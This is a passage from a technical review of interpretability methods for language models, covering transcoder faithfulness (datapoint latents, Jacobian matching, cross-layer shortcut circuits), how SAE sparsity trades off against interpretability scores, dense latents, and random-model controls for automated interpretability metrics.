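For an input of −0.4, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Olah trained transcoders on random inputs in which each number was either zero or somewhere between −1 and 1. The transcoders recovered the two units per number almost exactly.

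He then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input $p$ had 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra latent for it, which Olah calls a datapoint feature and which adds the following to the output:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the latent fires only when the first three numbers add up to more than 2. On the repeated input, their sum is 3, so the latent fires at strength 1 and outputs exactly $p$, the right answer. The latents for the three individual numbers remained, but their directions had rotated so that they no longer fired on the repeated input.

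The original layer has no unit for this combination. It activates three units on the repeated input, while the transcoder activates one latent. At a repetition rate of 5%, saving two active latents on each repeat lowers the average L0 by 0.1. This saving justifies a latent only because the input repeats often enough and training includes a sparsity penalty. When Olah varied the repetition rate and the sparsity pressure, their product determined whether datapoint latents appeared.

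The two mechanisms give the same output on the repeated input but respond differently to small changes in it. A layer's Jacobian is a table of these responses, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the first three positions, the original layer and the example latent have these Jacobians:

$$J_{\mathrm{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\mathrm{latent}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

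Raising the first number from 1 to 1.01 should change only the first output. The datapoint latent raises all three.

Olah therefore added a term to the loss that penalises the squared difference between the two Jacobians. Computing them in full would take too much compute for a large layer, but comparing how the two networks respond to small input changes in random directions gives an estimate of the difference with much less. With this term, the datapoint latent disappeared, although the three ordinary latents remained slightly rotated.

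Jacobian matching has weaknesses of its own. A transcoder could satisfy it by adding latents with large weights and very negative biases, which barely fire but have steep slopes. A perfect match may also be undesirable in a model with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the layer's Jacobian includes small responses related to those other features, which a good description of the active feature should leave out. Olah presents all of this as preliminary results, with low confidence. Datapoint latents are not always wrong, since real models probably do memorise some inputs.

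### Two steps turned into one

Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in another way, by skipping a step. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1) \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
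$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1) \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

One of $e$ and $f$ equals 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The other two neurons do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

It equals 1 only if both XORs are true. The network therefore takes two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. It used only eight first-layer latents, which acted as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer at the same time. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was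 false. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced all the outputs, but their second-layer latents read the intermediate results, as the real neuron does.

When the expression is true, the real network activates three neurons and the lookup table activates one latent. On the other twelve inputs, the table uses two or three latents, while the network activates at most one neuron. Averaged over all inputs, the table has about 2 active units and the network has 1.25, so the table is less sparse than the network it replaces. But the transcoder needs some first-layer latents anyway to reproduce the first layer, and making them write to the second layer as well requires almost nothing extra.

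The reason is the form of the sparsity penalty. In the version used by Ameisen and colleagues, a latent with strength $a$ adds

$$\lambda \tanh(c\,\|W\|\,a)$$

to the loss, where $W$ joins the latent's decoder directions for all layers into one long vector and $c$ is a constant. Joining four directions of equal length gives a vector only twice as long as each of them, so writing to four layers doubles $\|W\|$ instead of quadrupling it. The tanh function also levels off at 1. Suppose that $c\,\|W\|\,a$ is 2 for a latent that writes to one layer, which makes its penalty $0.96\lambda$. Writing equally strongly to three more layers raises the penalty to just under $\lambda$. Three new latents of the original kind, one in each of those layers, would add $2.89\lambda$. TopK counts only active latents, so there the extra decoders cost nothing at all.

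### Signs of the shortcut in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so the evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. If cross-layer transcoders move later computation into early latents, their early layers should have unusually many active latents. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with 10,000 latents per layer, of which about 12 to 15 were active on average. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same data had similar numbers in every layer.

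The pattern is less simple in a larger model. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and let each token's 360 active latents fall in any layer. Most of the middle layers received 12 to 14 latents each because they were the hardest to reconstruct. But layer 3 received 13.8 despite being easy to reconstruct, and layer 36 received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both figures to the fact that latents can write to later layers with few extra activations. Early latents therefore seem to do some of the last layers' computation, but the active latents don't have to be concentrated in the early layers.

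Lange and colleagues also traced which latents contributed to Gemma-2-2B's most likely next token. Contributions built up steadily through the layers with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. The researchers report using 60 prompts in their description of the experiment but 45 in the graph's caption. The comparison is imperfect because different groups trained the two kinds of transcoder. Cross-layer transcoders are also meant to merge repeated latents into the earliest one, which shifts some contributions towards early layers, so it's unclear from this result whether the shift reflects useful merging or skipped steps.

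A case study on the same model tries to identify a skipped step. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, two groups of late latents produce this prediction. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The second group also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing it changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

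They found no counterpart to this group in the cross-layer graph, which connected latents for individual tokens almost directly to the output. A reader of that graph would conclude that Gemma had simply memorised the licence, while a reader of the per-layer graph would conclude that Gemma relied heavily on general grammar. The suppression experiments support the second conclusion, but Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be right and that the intermediate step could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

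They suggest penalising each decoder separately, so that writing to four layers would incur about the same penalty as using four latents. One reader who tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how unevenly activity was spread across layers. That penalty still used tanh, so it may have increased very little when latents that were already strong used extra decoders. Another suggestion is to let latents write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts.

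### Whether the route matters if the outputs are right

In an online discussion of the Boolean model, a commenter asked for inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder and the network give different outputs, such as values other than 1 and −1. The commenter argued that faithfulness is about behaviour on new inputs, and that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions there. One of the researchers replied that two circuits could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but a description of one would still be false of the other. The commenter replied that such a difference was not a concern.

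Even on the commenter's terms, the Boolean lookup table fails if the predictions include what happens when someone intervenes on the network. For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, both $e$ and $g$ equal 1, so the output is 1. If a researcher sets $e$ to zero after the first layer, the real output falls to 0. The transcoder's circuit predicts no change, because its answer comes directly from the inputs. Researchers often use circuits to find out what they could remove or change in a model.

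Common quality measures would not reveal the problem. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph by how much of the influence on the output passes through latents rather than nodes representing reconstruction error. Their cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and their per-layer transcoders 0.37. But a transcoder with no reconstruction error gets a perfect score however it computes its output, so the Boolean lookup table would score 1.

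Tests that intervene on the model are more informative. Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents one at a time and measured the effect on later latents. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graphs was 0.72. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because their method nearly guarantees that direct effects match, so only the indirect effects test the graphs. They also made the same changes in the original model and in a copy whose MLPs were replaced by the cross-layer transcoder. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar results, so this test doesn't show that cross-layer transcoders are less faithful.

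### Comparing Jacobians in real models

Researchers have also used Olah's comparison of Jacobians to measure the faithfulness of transcoders for language models. Sparsity limits how closely a transcoder's Jacobian can match that of the original MLP. Each active latent responds to changes along only one input direction, so if 50 latents are active, a small change perpendicular to all 50 directions doesn't affect the transcoder's output, though it may affect the MLP's.

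Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, compared transcoders with a design that avoids this limit. Each of its sparse units applies a whole matrix to the input instead of writing along one direction. At the same L0, its Jacobian was much more similar to the MLP's than a transcoder's was. The similarity also held up better as the networks grew, whereas larger transcoders matched the MLP less well than smaller ones. It was about as easy to tell when a unit was active as when a transcoder latent was, but harder to work out what the unit did.

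Lindsey and colleagues were partly responding to the way Anthropic's transcoders had split addition into many narrow latents, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Each latent is easy to understand, but other research suggests that models represent numbers in a geometric structure and add them with simple transformations. A list of such latents would describe the results correctly but leave out that structure.

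*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from latents that closely copied single neurons of the original MLP. Those latents alone reached about 0.3, and all the others together reached about 0.05.

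The other latents may still be useful for reading activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the transcoder latent and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. In the text that activated the latent most strongly, it fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while neurons almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such phrases as separate units.

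One experiment replaced the MLP with only its most active neurons, plus a trained linear correction. This reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little to the model's behaviour. The neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents when strongly active, but harder to interpret over their full range of activation.

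Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations ranging from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a latent that correctly combined the computations of neurons in several layers might not resemble any one of them.

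## Sparsity, reconstruction and interpretability in language-model dictionaries

Because the true features of a language model are unknown, researchers usually judge its SAEs by L0, reconstruction error and an automated interpretability score. Lowering L0 almost always raises the error. The effect of lowering L0 on how easily people can understand the latents is harder to establish, because SAEs with different L0s often differ in other ways.

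### The standard plot

The standard way to compare SAE designs is to plot reconstruction error against L0, with a point for each SAE. The error falls as L0 rises, because more active latents can represent more of an activation, and the design with the lower curve is usually considered better.

Some plots replace reconstruction error with the damage an SAE does to the language model's predictions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) do this in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, using a score called loss recovered:

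$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary next-token loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 10.5, the score is 0.975. Setting a whole activation to zero raises the loss so much that most SAEs score well. An SAE that raised the loss twice as much, to 2.9, would still score 0.95.

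Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 below 100, the designs had a clear order on this plot, with BatchTopK best and the original L1-trained design worst. Most of the differences shrank between L0 values of 100 and 500. This order did not predict the results of the other tests well. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but at the usual values of L0 they did best on five of the eight tests.

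Principal component analysis rewrites activations using perpendicular directions ordered by how much variation they explain. With all its components, it reconstructs every activation perfectly but with almost no sparsity, since its L0 (the number of components used per activation) is about 2,300 for Gemma-2-2B. Its components also scored well below SAE latents on interpretability.

Researchers can also improve the curve by changing what L0 counts. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring sparsity over single latents sacrifices too much accuracy, because a layer with 30 active latents can vary its output in only 30 directions. Their replacement for an MLP keeps the dense hidden units and adds tens of thousands of sparse units, each rescaling every entry of the layer's output. It approximated MLPs better than transcoders did with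 the same number of active sparse units. But in GPT-2 it also uses 3,072 dense hidden units, so a list of 30 active sparse units leaves out much more of the computation than a list of 30 active transcoder latents.

### How a language model scores a latent

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the scoring procedure step by step in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* One latent they scored comes from a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of about 80, for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The language model judge described this latent as firing on forms of the word "energy" and related concepts in scientific contexts.

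To produce a description like this, a program runs text through the model and cuts out windows of 21 tokens. It takes 12 windows around the latent's strongest activations, 7 more chosen with a preference for stronger activations, and 10 at random. It counts the latent as active in a window if its activation on any token exceeds 1% of its maximum. The judge reads 15 of the active windows, with the active tokens in brackets, and writes a short description.

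The judge then receives the description and the 14 remaining windows, without brackets, and lists the windows in which it predicts the latent will fire. Suppose the "energy" latent is active in four of them and in none of the ten random ones. If the judge picks three of the four and also picks a random window about batteries, it classifies 12 of the 14 windows correctly, so the latent scores 0.86. A judge that picked no windows would classify ten correctly and score 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only a small improvement over picking none.

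An SAE's score is the average over a sample of its latents. Karvonen and colleagues used a very similar procedure on 1,000 latents per SAE, and Wang and colleagues averaged over 100.

### Changing only L0

Karvonen and colleagues trained each design at L0 targets of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, using the same data in the same order. This nearly isolates the effect of L0, although designs with a sparsity penalty didn't hit the targets exactly. They found that the best L0 depended on the test.

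| Test | What a good result requires | Where SAEs did best |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | A judge can tell from a description when a latent fires | Often at low L0 |
| Sparse probing | A single latent detects a labelled concept, such as a profession | Often at moderate L0 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender | Moderate L0 |
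| Absorption | The latent for a first letter fires on all words with that letter | High L0 |
| RAVEL | Editing latents changes the country the model assigns to Paris but not the language | High L0, above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting one concept's latents harms only the classifier for that concept | High L0, above 400 |
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text almost as well from the reconstruction | High L0 |

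Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise. They suspect that a low L0 forces the SAE to combine several concepts in one latent, which would explain the poor results on tests of how well it separates concepts.

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents, and L0 ranged from about 50 to 820. Automated interpretability scores were highest towards the sparse end and fell gradually as L0 rose. Neither group describes a drop in the score at the sparsest settings, although experiments with known features show that too low an L0 mixes features together. For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the best L0 at around 200. Lowering L0 from there to 50 may therefore make latents easier to describe but worse matches for what the model represents.

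The two sweeps gave opposite results on absorption. Karvonen and colleagues found less of it at higher L0, as Chanin and colleagues had in their direct tests on first letters. Wang and colleagues report that absorption stays low in sparse dictionaries and grows with L0, most clearly in Qwen.

Part of the decline in interpretability at high L0 may come from the scoring procedure. With 16,384 latents, the average latent fires on 0.3% of tokens at an L0 of 50 and on 5% at an L0 of 820. If firings were spread evenly and independently, the average latent would fire in about 6% of random 21-token windows in the sparser SAE and 66% in the denser one. The judge therefore faces a different test for the denser SAE, with many more weak activations that the description may not cover. Real firings are clustered, so the actual difference is probably smaller.

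Dictionary size also matters. When Karvonen and colleagues increased it from about 4,000 latents to about 65,000, automated interpretability rose even though L0 stayed in the same range. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires on 2% of tokens in the smaller dictionary and 0.1% in the larger one. Rare latents tend to have narrower meanings, which may be easier to put into words. The number of latents active per token and the rarity of each latent are different kinds of sparsity, and varying dictionary size changes only the rarity.

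### Ratings by people

People have also rated latents, usually without knowing which method produced them. In early work, Bricken and colleagues found latents much easier to interpret than neurons. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that people rated JumpReLU latents about as interpretable as those of competing designs. Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 transcoder latents with 50 SAE latents in a blind test, and the difference in interpretability was small enough to be due to chance. Automated scores have not clearly distinguished designs either. Karvonen and colleagues cite a finding that language models' judgements correlate with human ones on this kind of task.

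None of these ratings isolates the effect of sparsity. SAE designs differ in how they select active latents and in what their training rewards. Latents and neurons differ in even more ways. A dictionary usually has many more latents than the layer has neurons, and size alone raises the automated score. Latents are also trained to help reconstruct activations, while neurons are trained with the rest of the language model to predict text. The ratings are good evidence that people can name many latents, but not that low L0 is the reason.

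### A stronger encoder at a similar L0

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the encoder and kept L0 nearly the same. They prove that an ordinary encoder, which computes one weighted sum per latent, cannot always find the right sparse description, even when a slower method could. If three features share two dimensions, for example, the encoder's three weighted sums are the coordinates of a point that always lies on one plane. Setting the negative values to zero cannot move every point on that plane to its correct position.

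They therefore gave the encoder a hidden layer and compared it with an ordinary SAE on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. They also tried sparse coding, which searches for the best latents separately for each activation. Each method learned a dictionary of 16,896 latents. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 500 latents per method and tested them, with the results scored by F1.

| Method | L0 | Reconstruction error (normalised) | Median F1 |
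|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 35.7 | 0.061 | About 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 31.1 | 0.055 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | About 18.6 | 0.070 | About 0.6 |

The difference of 4.6 active latents between the SAE and the stronger encoder is probably too small to explain such a large gain in interpretability. Sparse coding had about half the SAE's L0 but scored no better. This comparison is weaker evidence because O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained sparse coding poorly. Its codes also contained no exact zeros, so its L0 depends on treating values below 0.00001 as inactive.

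A higher score for the stronger encoder doesn't show that its latents are more faithful to the model. Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder because a more powerful one might extract features that the language model does not use. For instance, an encoder with a hidden layer could combine two pieces of information that the model keeps separate at layer 9, producing a latent that is easy to name but plays no part in the model's computation. O'Neill and colleagues consider this limit on the encoder too strict, because the activations result from many rounds of complex computation. Their experiment measured only how well descriptions predicted activations, so it cannot settle this disagreement.

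They also tested descriptions mainly on strong activations, so they would miss cases where a latent has a clear meaning when it fires strongly but a much vaguer one when it fires weakly.

### Latents that are active on much of the text

If sparsity were a reliable sign of a real feature, latents that fire very often would mostly be training errors. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, working mainly with Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens.

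In one experiment, researchers removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents at layer 25 from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. Training for longer did not get rid of them. The SAE therefore seems to learn dense latents because something in the activations is dense.

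Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens belong to such a pair. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had seen opposing latents in GPT-2 Small and suspected that optimisation had failed, because the less active latent in each pair looked uninterpretable. The retraining experiment is evidence that at least some pairs represent a real direction.

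Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified several kinds of signal in the dense latents:

- Some track the position of a token in the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small too, where the two densest latents fired on about 40% and 35% of tokens. One grew stronger later in the text and the other earlier.
- Some in the early layers distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
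- Some near the output raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that begin with a certain letter. At layer 25, these made up 20% of the dense latents.
- Some affect how certain the model is about its next token. Removing the direction of one such latent had a large effect on the spread of the model's predictions. The effect was much smaller when the researchers froze a step that rescales the activations, which suggests that the model uses this direction through the rescaling.

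It makes sense for a model to keep some information available at all times. To predict a full stop, for example, it helps to know how long the sentence already is. A sparsity penalty discourages latents for this information, however useful it is. The dense latents in that SAE included 21 letter latents, which implies about 105 dense latents in total. Each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, so by this rough estimate the dense latents together add more than 10 to the SAE's L0.

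Another group of dense latents seems to change meaning from one text to the next. In one passage, a pair of these latents appeared to distinguish facts about casinos from a search for a buyer. In another, they distinguished healthcare from a press conference. When the researchers strengthened one latent in a pair, the model's continuation often moved towards the topic it had marked in that passage. Another language model judged which topic each continuation matched. For the pairs with the clearest effects, it could not decide in 2% to 5% of cases when shown examples from the same passage, but in 53% to 80% when shown examples from elsewhere.

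If this reading is right, no single description of such a latent would predict where it activates, so it would get a low interpretability score even though it has an understandable role. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that the latents could instead represent a general property that is hard to name.

The results explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Some of the others may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, and even those that represent a real dense signal may divide it differently than the model does. The results are still evidence against adding a penalty to remove all dense latents, as some researchers have tried, because it would make the dictionary tidier by hiding information that the model uses.

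### Neurons as a sparse basis

The case for SAEs rests partly on the idea that a model's own neurons give a less sparse account of its computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues dispute this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), reporting that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. On a standard subject-verb agreement test, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. In a task that requires going from a city to its state and then to the state capital, small groups of neurons carried out individual steps, such as finding the state, and the researchers could change the model's answer by intervening on them.

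Sparsity here means that few neurons matter for a given behaviour. A layer can be sparse in this sense and still have a high L0, because many other neurons can be active on the same token without affecting the answer.

Neurons also have an advantage in faithfulness, because they are parts of the model and have no reconstruction error. But they are harder to interpret. SAE latents clearly outscored MLP neurons on the automated interpretability test of Karvonen and colleagues. If the two results hold for the same models and tasks, neurons and latents can be equally sparse but differ considerably in how easy they are to describe. The comparison is loose, because the scores cover a random sample of latents or neurons, while a circuit contains only those that matter for one task. The neurons in a circuit may be easier to interpret than most.

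### Dictionaries with a few dominant latents

An average score gives every latent equal weight, although some contribute far more to the reconstruction than others. Zhang and Wang (2026) address this in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a study of more than 600 SAEs. They define the dominance of latent $i$ on an input $x$ as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

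If three latents are active on an input with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Averaging over inputs gives each latent's mean dominance. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the activation on a typical input, although the dictionaries had thousands of latents. In some SAEs, they accounted for more than 30%.

Sparser SAEs tended to have higher dominance. In GPT-2 Small, this held for 17 of the 18 combinations of SAE design and dictionary size. Zhang and Wang therefore ask whether a stronger sparsity constraint divides activations into finer units. L0 would fall either way, but the constraint might mainly suppress the weaker latents, so that a few strong ones account for more of the reconstruction.

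DAME is a new score designed to test whether dominant latents are easy to interpret. A simple test of whether a latent fires can miss a second meaning. Suppose a latent responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but fires on only 0.01% of tokens. If the test passages are a random sample, they will probably mention neither, and a description that covers only Socrates will look perfect. A latent that fires on almost everything, by contrast, leaves hardly any inactive passages to test.

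Each DAME question gives a judge three passages, one each with low, medium and high activation for a latent. The judge ranks them using only a description of the latent, and an answer counts only if the whole order is right, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Zhang and Wang tested DAME on 80 artificial latents, comparing a correct description of each with one that swapped high and medium activation. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80. A score based on predicting activation strengths did so for 67, and scores based only on whether the latent fires did so for at most 22.

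They divided each SAE's latents into quarters by mean dominance. The judge ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs and is very unlikely to be due to chance. It was largest for BatchTopK, where accuracy rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant one.

The gap remained when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions, compared latents with similar firing rates, or used different language models to write and judge the descriptions. It also appeared in public SAEs for larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. They found no significant gap for Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, or for JumpReLU SAEs. This may be because these SAEs had a high L0 at the settings used. In synthetic tests with better control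 of sparsity, JumpReLU had the largest gap.

Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so that they add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Some of these partners fire mostly on different tokens. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the", and another fires on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Yet their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations raised the probability of the same word, "aim", in most of the prompts tested. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, where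 the SAE splits one direction between several latents that each fire in their own context.

Sharding can occur with a low L0 because usually only one of the latents fires at a time. It also leaves the reconstruction intact, and each latent may get a good description of its own context. A reader would see "the" and possessives as separate causes and could miss that both latents push the model in the same direction. About a fifth of the latent pairs with similar decoder directions fired at largely separate positions, though this alone does not show that both latents in every such pair affect the model in the same way.

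Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only a share of the activation. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found dense latents that represent directions with large activations but little direct effect on the next token, so a dominant latent isn't necessarily influential. The link between sparsity and dominance is also a correlation across SAEs, so it does not establish that lowering L0 makes the dominant latents harder to interpret.

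### Why a dictionary should still be sparse

Zhang and Wang nonetheless keep sparsity as one of five criteria for a good dictionary. It requires that only a few latents be active on each input. The other four criteria describe a one-to-one match between latents and concepts: every concept should have a latent, no two latents should represent the same concept, each latent should represent only one concept, and no latent should go unused.

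They justify the last criterion separately. A dictionary could match concepts perfectly and still activate thousands of latents on one input, and nobody could use an explanation that long. On this view, L0 must be low so that people can read the explanation, and the accuracy of the match has to be established in other ways. It also follows that once an explanation is short enough to read, shortening it further is worthwhile only if this helps the reader more than it harms the description.

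## Controls and audits of interpretability scores

If a high score is evidence that a sparse dictionary has found units a model learned, the score should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues checked saliency maps this way by randomising a network's weights. Researchers have since applied the idea to SAEs, randomising either the language model or parts of the SAE.

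### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. One version used the weights from before training began. Another replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. All the main experiments used TopK SAEs with an L0 of 32.

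They also built a control that should fail. It used the trained model but gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so no token had a consistent representation.

Their main score was fuzzing, in which a program marks some tokens in a passage and a language-model judge decides from a latent's description whether the latent fires on them. For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. SAEs also reconstructed the randomised models' activations about as well as the trained model's, and much better than the control's.

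On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues reduced the number of active latents (L0) from 32 to 4 and made the dictionary 32 times smaller. Reconstruction became clearly worse, but the automated scores stayed similar.

A likely reason for the overlap is that text is already sparse. Each position holds one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and most words are rare. Suppose that $z$ lists the strengths of many features, few of them present at once, and the columns of $D$ are their directions, so the activation is $x = Dz$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

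$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ is as sparse as before, so an SAE can look for the new directions just as it would have looked for the old ones. The SAEs for the largest model had about five latents for every token in the vocabulary, more than enough to give each token its own. The control fits this explanation, because it breaks the link between tokens and directions.

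Random networks may also create sparse structure. In toy experiments, data became easier to reconstruct from a few latents after passing through a small random network, even when the data were Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in transformers. Either way, an SAE's success at reconstructing activations from a few latents is weak evidence that the model learned to store features in superposition.

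The latents themselves did differ between trained and randomised models. In layer 20 of a fully randomised model, one latent fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The judge described it as responding to people or entities with authority or possessions. As a measure of this simplicity, the researchers calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents responded to many tokens but still had accurate descriptions. Latents from randomised models mostly responded to one token or a few, and those that responded to more had worse descriptions.

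The study shows that a high average score can come from latents that detect single words. It doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, a conclusion that Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. They add that a random network still computes something, if only by passing on the structure of its input, and an SAE might describe that computation faithfully.

In some earlier controls, trained and random models differed more clearly. Bricken and colleagues found much lower automated scores for a randomised one-layer transformer than for a trained one, which is consistent with the gap in the smallest Pythia models. SAEs also found far more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily sparse in the input, whereas words are.

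### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. Besides their synthetic test, they trained three kinds of restricted SAE on Gemma-2-2B:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions. The encoder learns when each latent fires.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
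- A frozen encoder keeps random weights, which largely fix the inputs each latent responds to. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table shows averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing uses a single latent. The causal editing score comes from the RAVEL test, which averages success at changing the chosen attribute and success at leaving the others unchanged.

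| SAE | Variation explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Guessing, or an edit that changes nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The automated interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

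Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison at L0 values from 80 to 320. At an L0 of 225, the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE both reached 0.70 on probing, and the frozen encoder reached 0.65. At 320, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.78 on causal editing, slightly above the fully trained SAE.

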